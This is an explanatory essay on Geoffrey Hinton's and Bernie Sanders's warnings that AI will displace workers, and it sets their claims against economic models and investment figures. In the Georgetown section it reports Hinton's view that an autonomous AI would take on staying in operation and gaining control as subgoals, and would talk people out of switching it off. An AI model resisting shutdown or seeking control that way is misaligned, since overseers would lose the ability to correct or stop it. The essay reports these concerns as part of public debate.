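# Geoffrey Hinton and Bernie Sanders on AI and jobs

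## Who Hinton and Sanders are and when they have spoken together

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is the US senator most identified with left-wing labor politics. Neither is an economist, but since late 2025 both have warned, sometimes together and more often apart, that AI companies stand to profit by replacing workers. Hinton also believes that AI may slip out of human control, and Sanders has taken up that warning.

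### Hinton's career and politics

Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, according to Royle's *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (2023). A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It learns from examples. For each one, the network produces an answer, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network can recognize a face or continue a sentence without anyone having written rules for doing so. In 1986, Hinton co-authored the paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how much to adjust each connection.

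For much of Hinton's career, most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end. That changed in 2012, when a network that two of his University of Toronto students built with him won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in 2013 for $44 million. Hinton then worked at Google for a decade, during which he received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing.

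Hinton resigned in 2023, at 75. Fortune (2023) reported that he had left specifically to speak about the dangers of unchecked AI, and that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had spent fifty years trying to build models that learn a little like the brain does, and had only recently concluded that the big models were better than the brain. He worried most about control, and told the Guardian that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones.

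That Guardian interview, from May 2023, is also the fullest statement of Hinton's politics from those years. He called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of the media and of "the means of computation", a play on Marx's "means of production". He said Google, his former employer, was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect of a company under capitalism, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders rather than everyone. He blamed the system that companies work in more than the people who run them, and has continued to do so. In March 2026, he complained that the industry looks to short-term profits and gives little thought to where the technology ends up, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*.

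In the same 2023 interview, Hinton said "I'm not a policy guy" and that he wished he had a remedy as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon. His expertise also has limits when he talks about jobs. He knows as well as anyone what neural networks can do and how fast they are improving, but whether employers will then hire fewer people depends on wages, prices and what customers want, and his training gives him no special authority on those.

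Hinton's criticism of politicians has become blunter. In an October 2026 interview, he attacked President Trump, faulting his understanding of AI among other things. Common Dreams covered the interview under the headline *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026). It will now be harder to present Hinton to Republican senators as a neutral scientist.

### Sanders's career and politics

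Sanders entered the House of Representatives in 1991 and the Senate in 2007, and ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. He has focused throughout on the power of the very rich. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, describes him as a left-wing economic populist. He leads the minority side of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions as its ranking member. A ranking member can direct staff to investigate and publish, but the chair, who comes from the majority, decides which hearings and votes take place. This may be partly why so much of Sanders's work on AI has taken the form of staff reports, letters, public talks and invitations to colleagues.

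Sanders came to AI through jobs and inequality. By the spring of 2023 he had already proposed a "robot tax", a levy on companies that replace workers with machines. In October 2025 he released a staff report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. In his office's press release for the report, he said that the people now racing to replace workers were the same oligarchs "who have rigged our economy for decades", and he named Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. For Sanders, AI is the latest part of a fight he has been having for most of his life. Soon after meeting Hinton at Georgetown, he wrote an opinion piece titled *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. His first question in it is who should be in charge of the change AI brings, which a handful of the world's wealthiest people now control.

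Both men would describe themselves as on the left, but they differ in emphasis here. Hinton talks about incentives that would push any company the same way, while Sanders talks about particular billionaires and what they want. If Hinton is right, replacing the current owners with better-intentioned ones would not change much as long as the new owners also answered to shareholders.

### The record of their contacts

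The list below covers every known occasion when Hinton and Sanders were in touch or appeared on the same program. It also includes one republished article that could be mistaken for a new occasion.

- May 2023: Hinton told the Guardian that Sanders, Musk and the White House had all contacted him after he left Google, as The Decoder (2023) also reported. He was willing to advise them, but warned that they might not like what they heard.
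- 18 November 2025: Sanders interviewed Hinton in front of an audience in Gaston Hall at Georgetown University, in Washington. This is the main public conversation between them, and the one in which Hinton argued that the workers AI displaces will have no other jobs to go to.
- 28 December 2025: Both men gave interviews to CNN's Sunday program "State of the Union", separately.
- 16 August 2026: Fortune republished an article about the Georgetown conversation.
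- 16 September 2026: Sanders convened a private, bipartisan briefing for senators, with Hinton on the list of invited experts.

Hinton and Sanders spoke at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025, at an event called "AI: The Promise and the Peril" hosted by the university's Institute of Politics and Public Service. The host's own recap, McCourt School of Public Policy's *AI* (2025), gives the date as "Tuesday, November 19th", but the Tuesday of that week was the 18th. The advisory that Sanders's staff sent out four days beforehand, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 18 November at 6 p.m., and the student newspaper and Georgetown's computer science department give the same date. Sanders was both interviewer and moderator. He wrote afterwards that he had wanted Hinton's views on a wide range of AI subjects,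 so the evening was never meant as a debate.

CNN interviewed the two men separately nearly six weeks later. Sanders said that profit and power drive the billionaires behind AI, and asked how people would pay for food, rent and health care if there were no jobs (The Washington Times, 2025). Hinton's tone was milder. He spoke of wonderful things arriving along with scary ones, thought that some companies had balanced safety against profit more responsibly than others, and wanted the government to do more to test chatbots, which reports had by then linked to suicides. Sanders also used the Georgetown conversation as evidence. He told CNN that Hinton expects AI to be smarter than people soon, and that the old fear of AI running the world was therefore less outrageous than it had seemed, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI, says 'science-fiction fear' of it running the world*.

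In April 2026 Sanders convened a panel of four Chinese and American computer scientists, which did not include Hinton. All four agreed that warnings like Hinton's, which put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

A week before the September briefing, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Hinton would attend with two other researchers. Three days after the scheduled date, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, referred to the briefing as having taken place.

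### The August 2026 article and the endorsement of Bill Gates

Fortune published Fore (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, on 4 December 2025. Fore (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, published on 16 August 2026, is an updated version of that story and does not report a new meeting. It acknowledges the earlier version in a note at the foot and dates the conversation with Sanders to November 2025.

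The December and August texts are nearly identical, and neither Hinton nor Sanders says anything new in the later one. The August text removes Bill Gates from the headline, changes "a recent discussion" to "a November 2025 discussion", and dates the Nobel Prize to 2024 instead of "last year". But it repeats unchanged a December warning from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that unemployment among recent college graduates could reach 25 percent "in the next two to three years", so that period appears to start on the day of republication, although the forecast was already more than eight months old.

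News searches turn up no joint appearance by Hinton and Sanders in August 2026. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development. He quoted the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, but did not mention Hinton.

On 30 August, Sanders posted on X in support of a new essay by Microsoft founder Bill Gates that warned about AI's effect on jobs. Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026), an article written partly with AI tools, quotes him calling AI a "grave threat to jobs and the future of humanity" and urging Congress to stand up to the "Big Tech oligarchs". By Benzinga's summary, Gates argued that AI could disrupt both office and manual work, starting with entry-level and mid-level positions. He expected it to spread faster than earlier technologies because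 it runs on devices people already own and they can use it in ordinary language. He proposed reserving some jobs for humans, especially where empathy matters, and taxing AI and robots to fund retraining and a stronger safety net.

The pairing was odd because months earlier Sanders had put Gates on his list of the ultra-rich who control the move to AI, and on CNN he had cited with alarm Gates's remark that humans may not be needed for most things. Sanders and Gates still disagree about who should hold power over the technology. But Gates's tax is close to what Sanders had been proposing since 2023, and a warning about lost jobs is more useful to Sanders coming from a billionaire than from an ally. Gates's support is weak evidence that the warning is correct, since other people with as much at stake say the opposite. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to Gates by predicting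 job creation on a scale never seen before.

### What "replacing workers" can mean

Hinton, Sanders and Gates all talk about AI replacing workers or jobs disappearing. Economists split that idea into parts because the parts can move in different directions.

Displacement is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that people were paid to do. If an insurer buys software to read claim forms that its clerks used to read, the software displaces that part of their work. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, and it offsets displacement. The same insurer might need staff to visit claimants whose forms the software flags as suspicious. Hinton accepts that AI will create jobs but claims that reinstatement will fall far short of displacement. Testing that claim requires counting the jobs created as well as the jobs lost.

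Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a clerk has ten equally time-consuming tasks and software could handle six of them, the job's exposure is 60 percent. A job with high exposure won't necessarily disappear. An insurer might dismiss some clerks, keep them all and process more claims, or find that the software costs more than it saves. Studies that compare exposed industries with others need careful interpretation for the same reason. Goldman Sachs found that job openings have generally grown more slowly since 2022 in the industries more exposed to AI. AI replacing workers could explain this, but interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which may have led some of those industries to cut back on hiring.

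The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Suppose a firm has $100 left after paying its suppliers, and spends $60 on wages and keeps $40 as profit. If it replaces half its staff with an AI service costing $10, wages drop to $30, the firm's profit rises to $60, and the AI company receives $10. Workers' share of the $100 falls from 60 percent to 30 percent, plus whatever the AI company pays its own employees. The effect on the national labor share depends on where the dismissed workers go next. Even if they all find jobs and unemployment hardly changes, they may earn less than before while owners earn more. Much of what Sanders says about oligarchs is a prediction about the labor share, and it could come true without the mass unemployment that Hinton expects.

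Superintelligence, a term from a separate debate, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In 2023, Hinton asked people to imagine something as far above us in intelligence as we are above a frog. The term has since reached draft legislation, in a bill that Sanders's office announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to displace workers. Software that reads claim forms can replace a clerk while being bad at almost everything else, so the warning about jobs could prove right even if superintelligence never arrives.

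## The Georgetown conversation and the claim that displaced workers will have no other jobs

Hinton claimed at Georgetown that displaced workers will have no other jobs. Many economists are skeptical because people have feared for generations that machines would take all the work, and new work has kept appearing. Whether that history is a good guide depends mostly on whether AI will eventually match people at everything employers pay for.

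### What Hinton and Sanders said

Sanders interviewed Hinton, and then students asked questions, according to *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton’s Conversation on AI* (Higgins, 2025), an account by a Georgetown sophomore who attended. Nobody on stage was assigned to present the economists' case.

Hinton said that workers displaced by earlier technologies could usually find another kind of job, but that those displaced by AI "won't have other jobs to go to", at least "if AI gets as smart as people or smarter". Combs quotes the whole sentence in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*. The Hoya printed only the first half, which makes the claim sound unconditional. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy's recap, one of Hinton's early examples was call center workers. He described them as poorly trained and cheap to employ, and said AI could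 replace them with something cheaper and more capable. He also said that AI companies were counting on replacing workers to recover their investments.

Sanders asked whether Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Ellison worried about mass unemployment. Hinton thought they should but didn't, and that many of them hadn't understood that workers who aren't paid can't buy their products. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because money that stops going to workers goes to somebody else, and the owners of AI companies can spend it on luxuries or more data centers. A supermarket chain would have reason to worry, but total spending could still grow.

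Sanders also said in the conversation that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, both within the US and between countries. Landymore's *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society* reports Hinton's claim that robot soldiers would make it easier for powerful countries to invade small ones, because no dead soldiers would come home to cause political trouble. Both men worried about people relying on chatbots for companionship, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025). Hinton also explained why he thinks people could lose control of AI. A system that acts on its own has to break its goal into smaller ones, and he expects these to include staying in operation and gaining more control, whatever the original goal, in almost every case. In the exchange transcribed in Hot Air's *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025),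 he added that nobody could simply switch such a system off, because it would talk them out of it.

Hinton said unemployment seemed very likely "to a large number of people", which is more guarded than saying he was sure of it himself. He accepted that AI will create some jobs and, Fore reports, cautioned that all predictions, including his own, deserve heavy skepticism. He told Sanders that forecasting AI is like driving in fog: the next year or two are clear, but nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years. As evidence, he said that ten or fifteen years earlier, even believers in neural networks would have said that a system able to answer any question in ordinary language was 30 to 50 years away.

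In that example, experts underestimated AI, and Hinton seems to expect them to do so again. But if nobody can see ten years ahead, we can't know that mass unemployment will arrive by then. His claim is more convincing as an account of what would happen if AI matched people than as a prediction of when it will happen.

### The steps of the argument

Hinton didn't set the argument out formally. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

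1. Earlier machines replaced some human abilities and left others in demand. Tractors replaced muscle, and farm workers could move to jobs that needed nimble hands, conversation or judgment.
2. AI will become at least as capable as people at everything employers pay for.
3. New jobs will call on the same abilities, so AI will be able to do those jobs too.
4. AI will do the work for less than a person can live on.

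If all four premises are true, displaced workers will have no other jobs. Hinton more or less stated the first three, summing up the third as "any job they might do can be done by AI". He only hinted at the fourth, about cost, when he said that companies would sell AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply. The argument needs this as a separate premise because a machine that can do a job isn't always the cheapest way to do it.

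The premise about new jobs has some support in economics, though it may look like the doubtful one because nobody knows what those jobs will be. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work down into very small "atomistic" tasks, close to the basic functions of the brain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that can perform every task people can.) One of its examples is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. The job consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result, judging it and trying again, all of which people did long before AI. On this view, inventions create new jobs by recombining old tasks. If AI can do all of those tasks, the new jobs won't give workers anything to do that AI can't.

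### Displacement and reinstatement in the task model

*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, presents a model that helps clarify what Hinton is denying. In the model, an economy produces its output by completing many tasks, some of which machines can do. The set of tasks that people do shrinks through displacement and grows through reinstatement.

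A small example shows how the two can balance. Suppose 100 workers and some machines produce $10 million of output a year by completing ten tasks, and customers always spend a tenth of their money on each task. (The published model is more flexible.) People do six tasks and machines do four, so wages total $6 million, or $60,000 per worker, and the labor share is 60 percent.

Machines then take over one of the six tasks. Workers earn money from only five, so the wage bill falls to $5 million. All 100 can stay employed if their pay drops to $50,000, but at $60,000 there is money for only 83. Then somebody invents a new task that people do better than machines, and it makes one of the machines' old tasks obsolete. People again do six tasks out of ten, so the labor share returns to 60 percent and there is work for all 100 at the old pay. Some of them have had to change what they do, which may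 have been painful.

Now suppose AI can also do the new task for less money. Workers never get the task, and the wage bill stays at $5 million. If AI then takes over four more of the old tasks and every new one that anyone invents, people have one task left.

| Stage | Tasks people do | Wage bill | Pay if all 100 work | Jobs if pay stays at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | $6 million | $60,000 | 100 |
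| Machines take one task | 5 of 10 | $5 million | $50,000 | 83 |
| People get a new task | 6 of 10 | $6 million | $60,000 | 100 |
| AI takes the new task too | 5 of 10 | $5 million | $50,000 | 83 |
| AI takes four more, and all later new tasks | 1 of 10 | $1 million | $10,000 | 17 |

The table holds output at $10 million, which understates the benefits of automation, since firms automate to produce more cheaply. If the first round of automation raised output to $12 million, workers would earn $6 million from their five remaining tasks, and average pay would not fall. Higher output can therefore make up for a good deal of displacement. But with one task left, output would have to reach $60 million, six times its starting level, to keep average pay at $60,000.

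Acemoglu and Restrepo also identify a force that pushes the economy back toward balance. When automation makes labor cheap relative to machines, firms gain less from automating further and more from inventing tasks that use people. But in a brief summarizing the paper, they stress that new tasks are not guaranteed to arrive as fast as automation removes old ones (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). Hinton's outcome is also possible in their model, because the economy ends up automating every task if machines become cheap enough relative to wages.

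In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Hinton's claim that reinstatement will fall short of displacement is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because the balance was already shifting that way before today's AI existed. But he goes further than they do in expecting reinstatement nearly to stop. They assume that people have the advantage in new tasks, and AI as capable as people would remove that advantage.

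### The lump-of-labor objection

Economists often reply to fears about automation by pointing to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Suppose software makes insurance claims much cheaper to process. Premiums fall, and customers spend the savings on restaurant meals. Restaurants then need more cooks and waiters. The claims clerks may not become cooks, but total demand for workers need not fall.

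The historical record mostly supports this reply. Acemoglu and Restrepo note in their brief that John Maynard Keynes correctly predicted in 1930 that new technology would make people much richer, but was wrong that it would leave them without work. In 1965, the economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote that machines were gradually making human labor redundant. But the US added about 50 million jobs between 1980 and 2015, and Acemoglu and Restrepo associate about 60 percent of them with new job titles.

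Hinton knew this objection when he spoke at Georgetown, because he had addressed economists' appeals to earlier technologies in a Bloomberg interview less than three weeks before (Ma, 2025). His argument doesn't commit the fallacy, since he can agree that cheaper insurance leads to more restaurant meals and still argue that AI and robots would cook and serve them. Extra demand helps workers only where employers still need people to meet it.

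The objection does work against a cruder argument, which counts the tasks AI can do today and subtracts that many jobs. Until AI can do everything people can, demand for the work it can't do may rise a lot. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Hinton expected health care to be an exception to the job losses. The exception makes sense for the near future, when cheaper care could lead patients to want much more of it and clinics would still need staff. It is harder to defend for the later stage that his Georgetown argument describes, because AI as capable as a nurse, in a suitable robot body, could do the additional nursing too.

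The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which machines made redundant in the early 20th century. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. Hinton is in effect predicting that people will lose that advantage and become redundant too.

### The comparative-advantage objection

A stronger objection holds even if AI becomes better than people at everything. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a country can gain from trading with one that produces every good more efficiently, because the more efficient country does best by concentrating on the goods where its advantage is largest. The same logic applies to people and AI as long as computing power, or compute, is limited.

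Suppose an hour of compute can produce either $500 worth of drug research or answers to 50 customer emails. A person can answer five emails an hour and can't do drug research. The AI is ten times faster at email, but each email it answers costs the company $10 in lost research. Hiring the person to answer emails therefore saves the company $50 an hour, and it would pay up to that much for them. So the person still has a job even though AI is better at it.

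But the wage depends on how scarce compute is. Suppose the company builds more data centers and runs out of valuable research to do, until one more hour of compute is worth only $20. Answering an email by machine now costs 40 cents, and a person's hour is worth $2. Email is still the person's best job by comparative advantage, but nobody can live on the pay. In a country with a minimum wage, an employer couldn't legally offer the job, and the result would be the unemployment Hinton talks about.

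*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a whole economy in which AI can do all valuable work and compute keeps growing. Restrepo, who has sat on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic since May 2025, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Food, energy and science are likely bottlenecks, and the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the model, AI eventually works on every bottleneck, though people can do some of that work too. If a bottleneck were left entirely to people, as a simple reading of Ricardo might suggest, their limited number would hold back the rest of the economy.

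What people earn in this economy follows a simple rule:

*wage = A × C*

Here *C* is the compute needed to reproduce the worker's most demanding task, and *A* is the value of the output that one more unit of compute yields. In the email example, *A* was first $500 an hour and *C* was a tenth of an hour, so the ceiling was $50. Workers left with supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this ceiling, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating their work too. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's view that most work may not be important enough to automate, but the jobs that survive for this reason have no prospect of steadily rising pay. Restrepo suggests customer support as a possible example of supplementary work, while Hinton named nearly the same job as the first to go.

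In the model, output grows with compute while wages stay tied to the value of an hour of human work, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and perhaps 10⁵⁴ for all the world's computers in the very long run. Eight billion brains would then add almost nothing to the total. By the same estimates, computers today perform about 10²¹ operations a second, as many as a thousand to a hundred thousand brains, which suggests that compute could stay scarce for some time. Comparisons with the brain can mislead, however. Korinek and Suh point out that a basic computer does a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

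### How low wages could go

In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below what they were before AGI, so he doesn't conclude that workers become poor. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. They could earn as much there as they used to. Since a competitive economy already puts everyone to their most productive use, staying outside the zone must pay at least as much.

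This is the best theoretical argument against Hinton's gloomier view, but it depends on which resources workers can use. Restrepo's model starts with no compute and leaves out land and other equipment, so people produce everything unaided, whereas actual workers use land, energy and machines. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other finite resources matter, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them, but he expects the damage to be limited, since AGI should also help expand supplies of land and energy. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so their total income could rise even if translators lost nearly everything while electricians did well.

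Korinek and Suh get a much worse result for workers from a similar starting point. In their model, workers are well paid before full automation because they are scarce and machines can't replace them in the hardest tasks. Once machines can do everything, the scarcity disappears and wages collapse. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. If you set capital to zero in Korinek and Suh's basic equations, the wage is the same as under full automation. Their workers end up earning only what they could earn with no machines at all, which is roughly the floor in Restrepo's paper and would be a disaster for anyone used to a modern income.

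*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives a compact version of the same idea, in which output is *Y = A·F(K, L + M)*. *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is labor and *M* is AI and robots. Because *L* and *M* are added together, a robot counts the same as a worker, and wages decline as robots accumulate.

In May 2023 Hinton estimated that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, so Korinek and Suh also simulated full automation in 5 years and in 20. In both simulations, wages collapse as automation nears completion, while the economy grows about ten times faster than in a business-as-usual scenario. If the supply of hard tasks never runs out, wages can instead rise forever. They can also keep rising if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them.

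These models can't show how many people would be unemployed, because they assume wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. Any harm to workers takes the form of low pay. Hinton's conclusion that displaced workers will have no other jobs therefore needs a further assumption, such as minimum wages or people refusing to work for almost nothing. The theory gives firmer support to Sanders's worry that the gains will go to owners, because even in Restrepo's relatively hopeful version nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. Economists remain unsure what would happen to pay. On the podcast empiricrafting, two economists discussed Restrepo's paper. One put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70 percent before reading it and 71 percent afterwards, while the other remained agnostic.

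### Whether AI will match people

Hinton's argument depends on AI matching people at everything employers pay for. If people keep some valuable abilities that AI lacks, displaced workers can move toward jobs that use them, as they did before. Otherwise, new kinds of work won't help them, and the open question is how low their pay will be.

Hinton didn't say that AI had reached this point in 2025. A month after Georgetown, he told CNN that AI had progressed even faster than he expected, particularly in reasoning, according to Fortune (2025). In the same interview, he predicted that in 2026 AI would become able to replace many jobs beyond call centers, Quartz reported. Landymore had objected in November 2025 that attempts to replace workers with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had often failed embarrassingly.

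That objection is much weaker a year later. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous mathematics problems that had been open for decades. It has become hard to name an ability used in desk work that looks permanently beyond AI. People still choose many of the problems and check much of the work, and those are new tasks of the kind that reinstatement requires. But these tasks draw on existing abilities, such as reading a result and judging whether it is good enough, and AI is getting better at those too.

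AI's progress in desk work is weaker evidence about its ability to do plumbing or care for the elderly. Both Restrepo and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* assume that machines will be able to do physical work as well. Until they can, displaced accountants can move into physical jobs, but they will have to compete with each other for them. Korinek and Suh simulated a similar case, in which AI rapidly automates a large block of work, such as cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because too many people compete for the remaining work. They recover only once the economy has built up enough capital to make workers scarce again.

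## The claim that AI investment pays off only by replacing workers

Hinton claims that companies have invested so much in AI that they can earn the money back only by selling a cheap substitute for workers. Sanders makes a similar claim but focuses on billionaires he names.

### Hinton's criticism in 2025

Hinton told Fortune in August 2025 that AI companies cared more about short-term profits than about the technology's long-term consequences. In September he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and "a huge rise in profits". He added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." He also gave the newspaper the same warning about trusting predictions that he later gave at Georgetown. *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026) recounts both interviews.

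Hinton went further on Bloomberg TV on 31 October. He said that, apart from charging fees for chatbots, the obvious way to make money from AI is to replace workers with something cheaper, and that the big companies are betting on that. When the interviewer asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he replied, "I believe that it can't." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reported the exchange in Fortune the next day. At Georgetown in November, he put it more mildly, saying that the companies were counting on replacing workers to recover their investments.

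The mild version of the claim is about what companies intend, and their statements to investors are good evidence of that. The claim that AI investment can't pay off without replacing workers is much stronger, because one realistic way to earn the money without replacing them would refute it. Neither version implies that the investment will pay off.

### The system or the billionaires

Six weeks before Georgetown, Sanders wrote an opinion piece for Fox News, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (Sanders, 2025). He asked why Musk, Ellison, Zuckerberg and Bezos were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and robotics. He doubted that they wanted to help Americans who live paycheck to paycheck, and thought they wanted more wealth and power. His examples included Musk's plan for Tesla to build millions of robots and the more than a million robots already in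 use in Amazon's warehouses.

Sanders's explanation focuses on the people who own the companies, while Hinton's focuses on competition. In Hinton's account, a company loses customers if its rivals cut costs with AI and it doesn't, no matter who owns it.

The spending supports Hinton here. Microsoft and Alphabet account for about half of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026, and none of the four men Sanders named runs either company. Bezos holds a minority of Amazon's shares and stepped down as chief executive in 2021, though Sanders describes the company as "owned by Jeff Bezos". Companies with such different owners are all spending this heavily, so the owners' characters can't explain much of the spending.

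Hinton said in 2023 that the law obliged Google to serve its shareholders. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a looser duty, which makes it a useful test of which part of the structure matters. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to offer shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose.

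But Anthropic also has $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment, and it can't cancel about $441 billion, or 70 percent, of that total (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Many of its customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Anthropic therefore has to find revenue regardless of its charter. If Hinton is right about the system, competition and fixed costs probably matter more than the legal duty he mentioned.

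Sanders's version has some merit, though. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. People with that much control can turn down profitable business. The disagreement also affects the choice of remedy, because public ownership would change who receives the profits, but a public owner with the same costs and competitors would still have a reason to sell AI that replaces workers.

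### How much revenue the spending requires

Capital spending is money a company spends on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips. When Hinton spoke to Bloomberg, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were forecast to spend $420 billion in the next fiscal year, up from $360 billion. In October 2026, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total roughly $740 billion, far more than the earlier forecast.

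The calculation below uses assumed numbers to illustrate how many workers AI would have to replace to pay for that investment. It treats the four companies and the AI labs that rent their computers as a single business, so payments between them cancel out.

1. Suppose the assets last five years. Each year's revenue then has to cover a fifth of the $740 billion, which is $148 billion.
2. Suppose that out of every $100 customers pay, $30 goes on running costs such as electricity and staff, and $20 is profit. That leaves $50 to pay for the assets.
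3. The business therefore needs revenue of $148 billion ÷ 0.5, or $296 billion a year for five years.
4. Suppose an employee costs $80,000 a year, and AI that does the same work sells for half that, $40,000. If all the revenue came from replacing workers, AI would have to replace $296 billion ÷ $40,000, or 7.4 million salaries.

In general:

*salaries replaced = K ÷ (L × s × P)*

*K* is capital spending, *L* is the life of the assets in years, *s* is the share of revenue left to pay for them, and *P* is the yearly price of AI that does one person's work.

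The assumption that half of revenue is spent on the assets has some support. Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026). That spending also covers electricity and the cloud companies' profit. A 20 percent profit margin is a more optimistic assumption. Anthropic's margin was 10 percent in the first half of 2026, even without counting the cost of paying staff in shares.

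The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year | Salaries replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | $296 billion | 7.4 million |
| Assets last 3 years | $493 billion | 12.3 million |
| Assets last 8 years | $185 billion | 4.6 million |
| Profit margin of 10 percent | $247 billion | 6.2 million |
| Profit margin of 30 percent | $370 billion | 9.3 million |
| AI labor costs $20,000 | $296 billion | 14.8 million |
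| AI labor costs $60,000 | $296 billion | 4.9 million |
| Half the revenue comes from other sources | $296 billion | 3.7 million |
| The companies spend $740 billion every year for five years | $1,480 billion by the fifth year | 37 million |

A lower price for AI means more salaries replaced, because the companies have to sell more of it to raise the same amount. A long asset life, low margin and high price give 2.6 million salaries, while a short asset life, high margin and low price give 31 million, so the method can't produce a precise number.

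The last row matters most because the other rows cover only one year's spending, and the companies show no sign of stopping there. If they keep investing at this rate, by the fifth year they will be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once. On the other hand, some of the $740 billion has little to do with AI, since it includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The jobs could also be anywhere in the world, because the companies have customers worldwide.

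### What the AI labs earn now

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July.

That is about a third of the $296 billion in the illustration. If all of it had replaced labor at $40,000 a job, AI would already have replaced 2.5 million workers. The true number must be lower, since some of the money comes from people who pay for a chatbot themselves and from programmers who use AI and still have their jobs.

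The gap could close quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters, and four quarters of growth at that rate would more than quadruple it. But growth had already slowed from the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled, and Parekh notes that the company expects growth to slow, possibly significantly.

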